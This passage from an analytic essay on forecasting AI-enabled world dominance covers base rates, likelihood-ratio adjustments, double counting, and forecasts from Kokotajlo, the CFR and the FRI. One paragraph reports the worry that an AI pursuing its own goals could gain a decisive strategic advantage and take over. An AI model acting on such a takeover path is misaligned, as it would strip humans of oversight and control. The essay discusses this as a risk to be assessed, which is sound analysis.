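Simple rules have a good record in political forecasting. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared the predictions of 284 experts with those of crude statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. The experts did worse on average. Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved the forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. The forecasters learned to look for comparison classes, but they also learned other techniques, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to base rates.

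Most of the tournament's questions were resolved within about a year, and many concerned events with long records, such as elections and border clashes, so success there is weaker evidence about a forecast for 2050. Kokotajlo also warns against a popular method, supposedly drawn from these tournaments, of making an outside-view estimate and an inside-view estimate and then blending them by intuition. He says that Tetlock does not advise this and that it is not a lesson from the tournaments.

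Good forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. This is a reason to be careful with past rates when the technology is changing quickly, although one surprise can't discredit a method and we don't know how far the superforecasters relied on base rates.

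### Adjusting the estimate for AI

A forecaster can start from a base rate and then adjust it for what is different about the new case. The usual method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. For each difference, the forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = how common the feature is in cases that end in dominance ÷ how common it is in cases that don't

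In Wilkinson's data, 10 of the 11 periods that led to hegemony or empire (91 percent) began with one state already far ahead, compared with 24 of the 82 other periods (29 percent). The likelihood ratio is 91 ÷ 29, or about 3.1. Multiplying the original odds of 11 to 82 by 3.1 gives odds of about 0.42 to 1, so a period that began with one state far ahead had about a 29 percent probability of leading to hegemony or empire. Counting those periods directly gives the same result (10 of 34).

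We can't count the cases for AI because no past leader had it, so the ratios have to come from judgement. The ones below are invented to show the method.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 percent probability of dominance in the next 25 years, which is near the middle of the earlier table. She thinks AI may let a leader grow faster than its opponents can organise. She judges that this would be true in 60 percent of the cases that end in dominance and 20 percent of those that don't, so the ratio is 3. Multiplying her starting odds of 1:9 by 3 gives 3:9, or a probability of 25 percent.

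The same fact can call for different ratios depending on the outcome being forecast. A second forecaster starts from the same 10 percent but asks about conquest of all the other great powers. He thinks secure nuclear weapons make this much harder, so he chooses a ratio of 0.2. His odds fall to 0.2 to 9, or about 2 percent. If he had asked about dominance by any means, including economic pressure and cyberattacks, he might have chosen 0.7, because nuclear weapons protect less against these. His estimate would be about 7 percent.

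The choice of starting reference class still matters after the adjustment. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises a probability of 3 percent to about 8 percent, and one of 31 percent to 57 percent.

### Counting a difference twice

The first forecaster might next consider that an AI leader needs no garrisons to hold its gains. This overlaps with the rapid growth she has already allowed for, since both partly describe a leader that can turn its revenue into more chips and more copies of its model. She should therefore give the second feature a smaller ratio than she would if she considered it alone. A ratio of 2 would bring her estimate to 40 percent, while a ratio of 1.2 would bring it to 29 percent.

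Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two features that always occur together counts the same evidence twice. Suppose 20 past cases ended in dominance and 100 didn't. Ten of the 20 had both feature A and feature B, and the other ten had neither. Of the 100, 25 had both and 75 had neither. Each feature was present in 50 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. Learning about B after A adds nothing, so the ratio for the pair is also 2. If the starting probability of dominance is 10 percent, finding both features raises it to 18 percent. Multiplying the odds by 2 twice would wrongly give 31 percent.

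A forecaster can also easily count speed twice, first by lengthening the period of exposure and then by raising the odds. If a decade with advanced AI contains a century of technological change, she could treat it as four periods of 25 years. At 10 percent each, the chance of at least one hegemony is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. If she then multiplied the odds by 3 because progress is fast, she would get 61 percent. She should use only one of these adjustments unless she can explain what the second adds.

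Features that move the estimate in opposite directions can depend on each other too. Combining the ratio of 3 for speed with the ratio of 0.2 for nuclear weapons gives about 6 percent. But if very fast progress helped a leader find submarines or stop missiles, nuclear weapons would protect its rivals less in the cases where speed mattered most. The ratio for nuclear weapons should then be closer to 1, which would raise the estimate.

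### Published forecasts

Kokotajlo estimated in 2019 that if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, there is at least a 30 percent chance that one project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. This is an estimate of whether one could gain the advantage, not a forecast of world domination. He did not expect a human group to take over the world, and was more worried that an AI with its own goals might. He thought a project that kept control of its AI might hold back and help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

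The chance of actual domination by this route depends on two more numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that such a takeoff has a 40 percent chance of happening and that a project able to dominate has a 25 percent chance of doing so. Multiplying these by Kokotajlo's 30 percent gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 3 percent. His 30 percent is a judgement informed by the Industrial Revolution, not a calculation from a count of past cases. He described his case as an argument by analogy and, at best, "one argument among many."

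An actor's willingness to use its advantage affects both the probability of a takeover and the definition of a decisive advantage. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an option nobody would use is hardly an advantage. It therefore requires an actor to have both the ability and a plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A weapon that would kill nearly everyone might qualify for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. Under this definition, the countries leading a joint AI project could also gain a decisive advantage without a war, through a treaty they could enforce. The essay gives no probability, but a forecast that used its definition would count some outcomes that few people would call a takeover.

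In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts about AI and world politics for its *AI Global Order Survey*. Many feared that AI laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. CFR asked the experts who was most likely to set the world's AI standards in practice by 2035, with choices that included powerful states acting alone, blocs of states, private firms, and nobody. Setting standards is a much weaker kind of power than controlling other states' foreign policy.

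The percentages in such a survey can also be shares of experts rather than probabilities. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 53 percent of respondents believed a conflict between the United States and China would fragment the governance of AI. If each of those respondents thought fragmentation was only slightly more likely than not, the average probability across all respondents could be below 53 percent.

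The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to a probability of concentrated power. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be rated authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are rated authoritarian now. With no assumption about AI, the median forecast was for little change. On the assumption that AI would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that four or more would be authoritarian, and a 5 percent chance that five or more would be.

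This outcome concerns how countries are governed internally. Two democracies could become authoritarian without any state dominating the others, and an American company could gain great power abroad while the United States stayed democratic. The experts who expected more authoritarian states mostly pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression. The institute's summary includes no historical base rate.

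The experts' forecast gives a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. If each country has the same independent chance, that implies about 12 percent for each, or 0.9 percent a year. This is three times the upper limit of 0.3 percent a year that we got from the record of rich democracies. India is much poorer than the countries in that record, which explains part of the gap. The experts may also expect democracies to fail together, since the same AI tools would be available to all their governments. In that case, a chance below 12 percent for each country could still produce a 25 percent chance of at least two failures.
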